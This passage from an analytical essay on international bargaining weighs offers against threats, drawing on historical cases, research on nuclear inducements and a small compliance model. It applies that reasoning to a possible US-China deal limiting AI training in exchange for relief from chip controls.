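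The rival may also take the benefit and change nothing, as Iraq did with American support in the 1980s. Much of that support didn't depend on any specific concession, so the case is a better argument against unconditional aid than against bargains. Delivering the benefit in stages reduces the risk, but a dispute over one stage can then end the whole agreement.

Offers also expose leaders to criticism at home. Baldwin wrote that when North Korea seized the *Pueblo* in 1968, nobody thought President Johnson could offer to buy the ship back, because paying would have looked dishonorable. An American president who paid China to limit its AI would probably face similar criticism, and a successor might cancel the deal. In *The End of Inhibition*, Bell (2023) attributes some of the past success of American nonproliferation policy to bipartisan agreement, which made long-term promises believable.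 Without such agreement, a later president can abandon a deal, as Trump did when he withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018.

### Offers with a threat in the background

Governments can usually make both offers and threats, and some research suggests that combining them works best. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Positive Inducements in International Statecraft*, a review of earlier studies, finds that incentives work better than sanctions and that combining the two works better than either alone. The political scientist Rupal Mehta reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons programs. *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), the Naval Postgraduate School's summary of a talk on her book, says that sanctions and rewards matter especially when the use of force remains possible. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly calls the book's evidence overwhelming.

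These findings are hard to reconcile with Petrovics's evidence that coercion often backfires. The results may differ partly because the researchers compare different things. A government that uses sanctions, rewards and military threats together probably cares a lot about the outcome, and may succeed because it puts in more effort. Petrovics tries to separate the effects of policies that a target faces at the same time, and so may miss the value of combining them.

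The model shows how a threat could either help an offer or spoil it. With both, and with no chance that force would take the thing in dispute, the target complies if

a·b + q·c ≥ V

The threat adds the expected punishment, q·c, which is 18 in this example, to the benefits of complying. But it may also increase V by making the target more afraid of exploitation.

| | Chance of later exploitation | Cost of complying | Expected benefit | Expected punishment | Result |
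|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer alone | 10% | 29 | 28 | 0 | Refuses |
| Threat adds some fear | 20% | 38 | 28 | 18 | Accepts |
| Threat adds more fear | 30% | 47 | 28 | 18 | Refuses |

The threat helps as long as the target puts the chance of exploitation below about 29 percent. It would help less if it also made the target doubt that the leader would deliver the reward. A threat is therefore more likely to help if it is limited and clearly tied to the demand, so that the target can see how complying would end it. A general threat against the target's government would be more likely to undermine the offer.

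Bas and Coe argue that a state will agree to stop pursuing nuclear weapons only if the alternative is costly conflict. In Spaniel's model, a believable threat of preventive war can stop a state from building weapons without any concessions. Neither result requires the leader to keep repeating the threat. If both sides already know that an uncontrolled race could end in war or sabotage, they may have enough reason to make a deal.

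*Getting What You Want* (Nincic 2010) finds that pressure was relatively ineffective against North Korea, Iran and Libya. But all three had lived under sanctions for years, so these cases don't show how they would have responded to offers alone. An American offer to China would likewise come with the chip controls already in place, and the United States could promise to relax them in return for limits on AI. But by November 2026 China was buying few of the H200 chips it was already allowed to have, so Beijing may value relief from the controls less than Washington expects. A mutual limit on training would be a bigger concession for the United States, but it might be closer to what Beijing wants.
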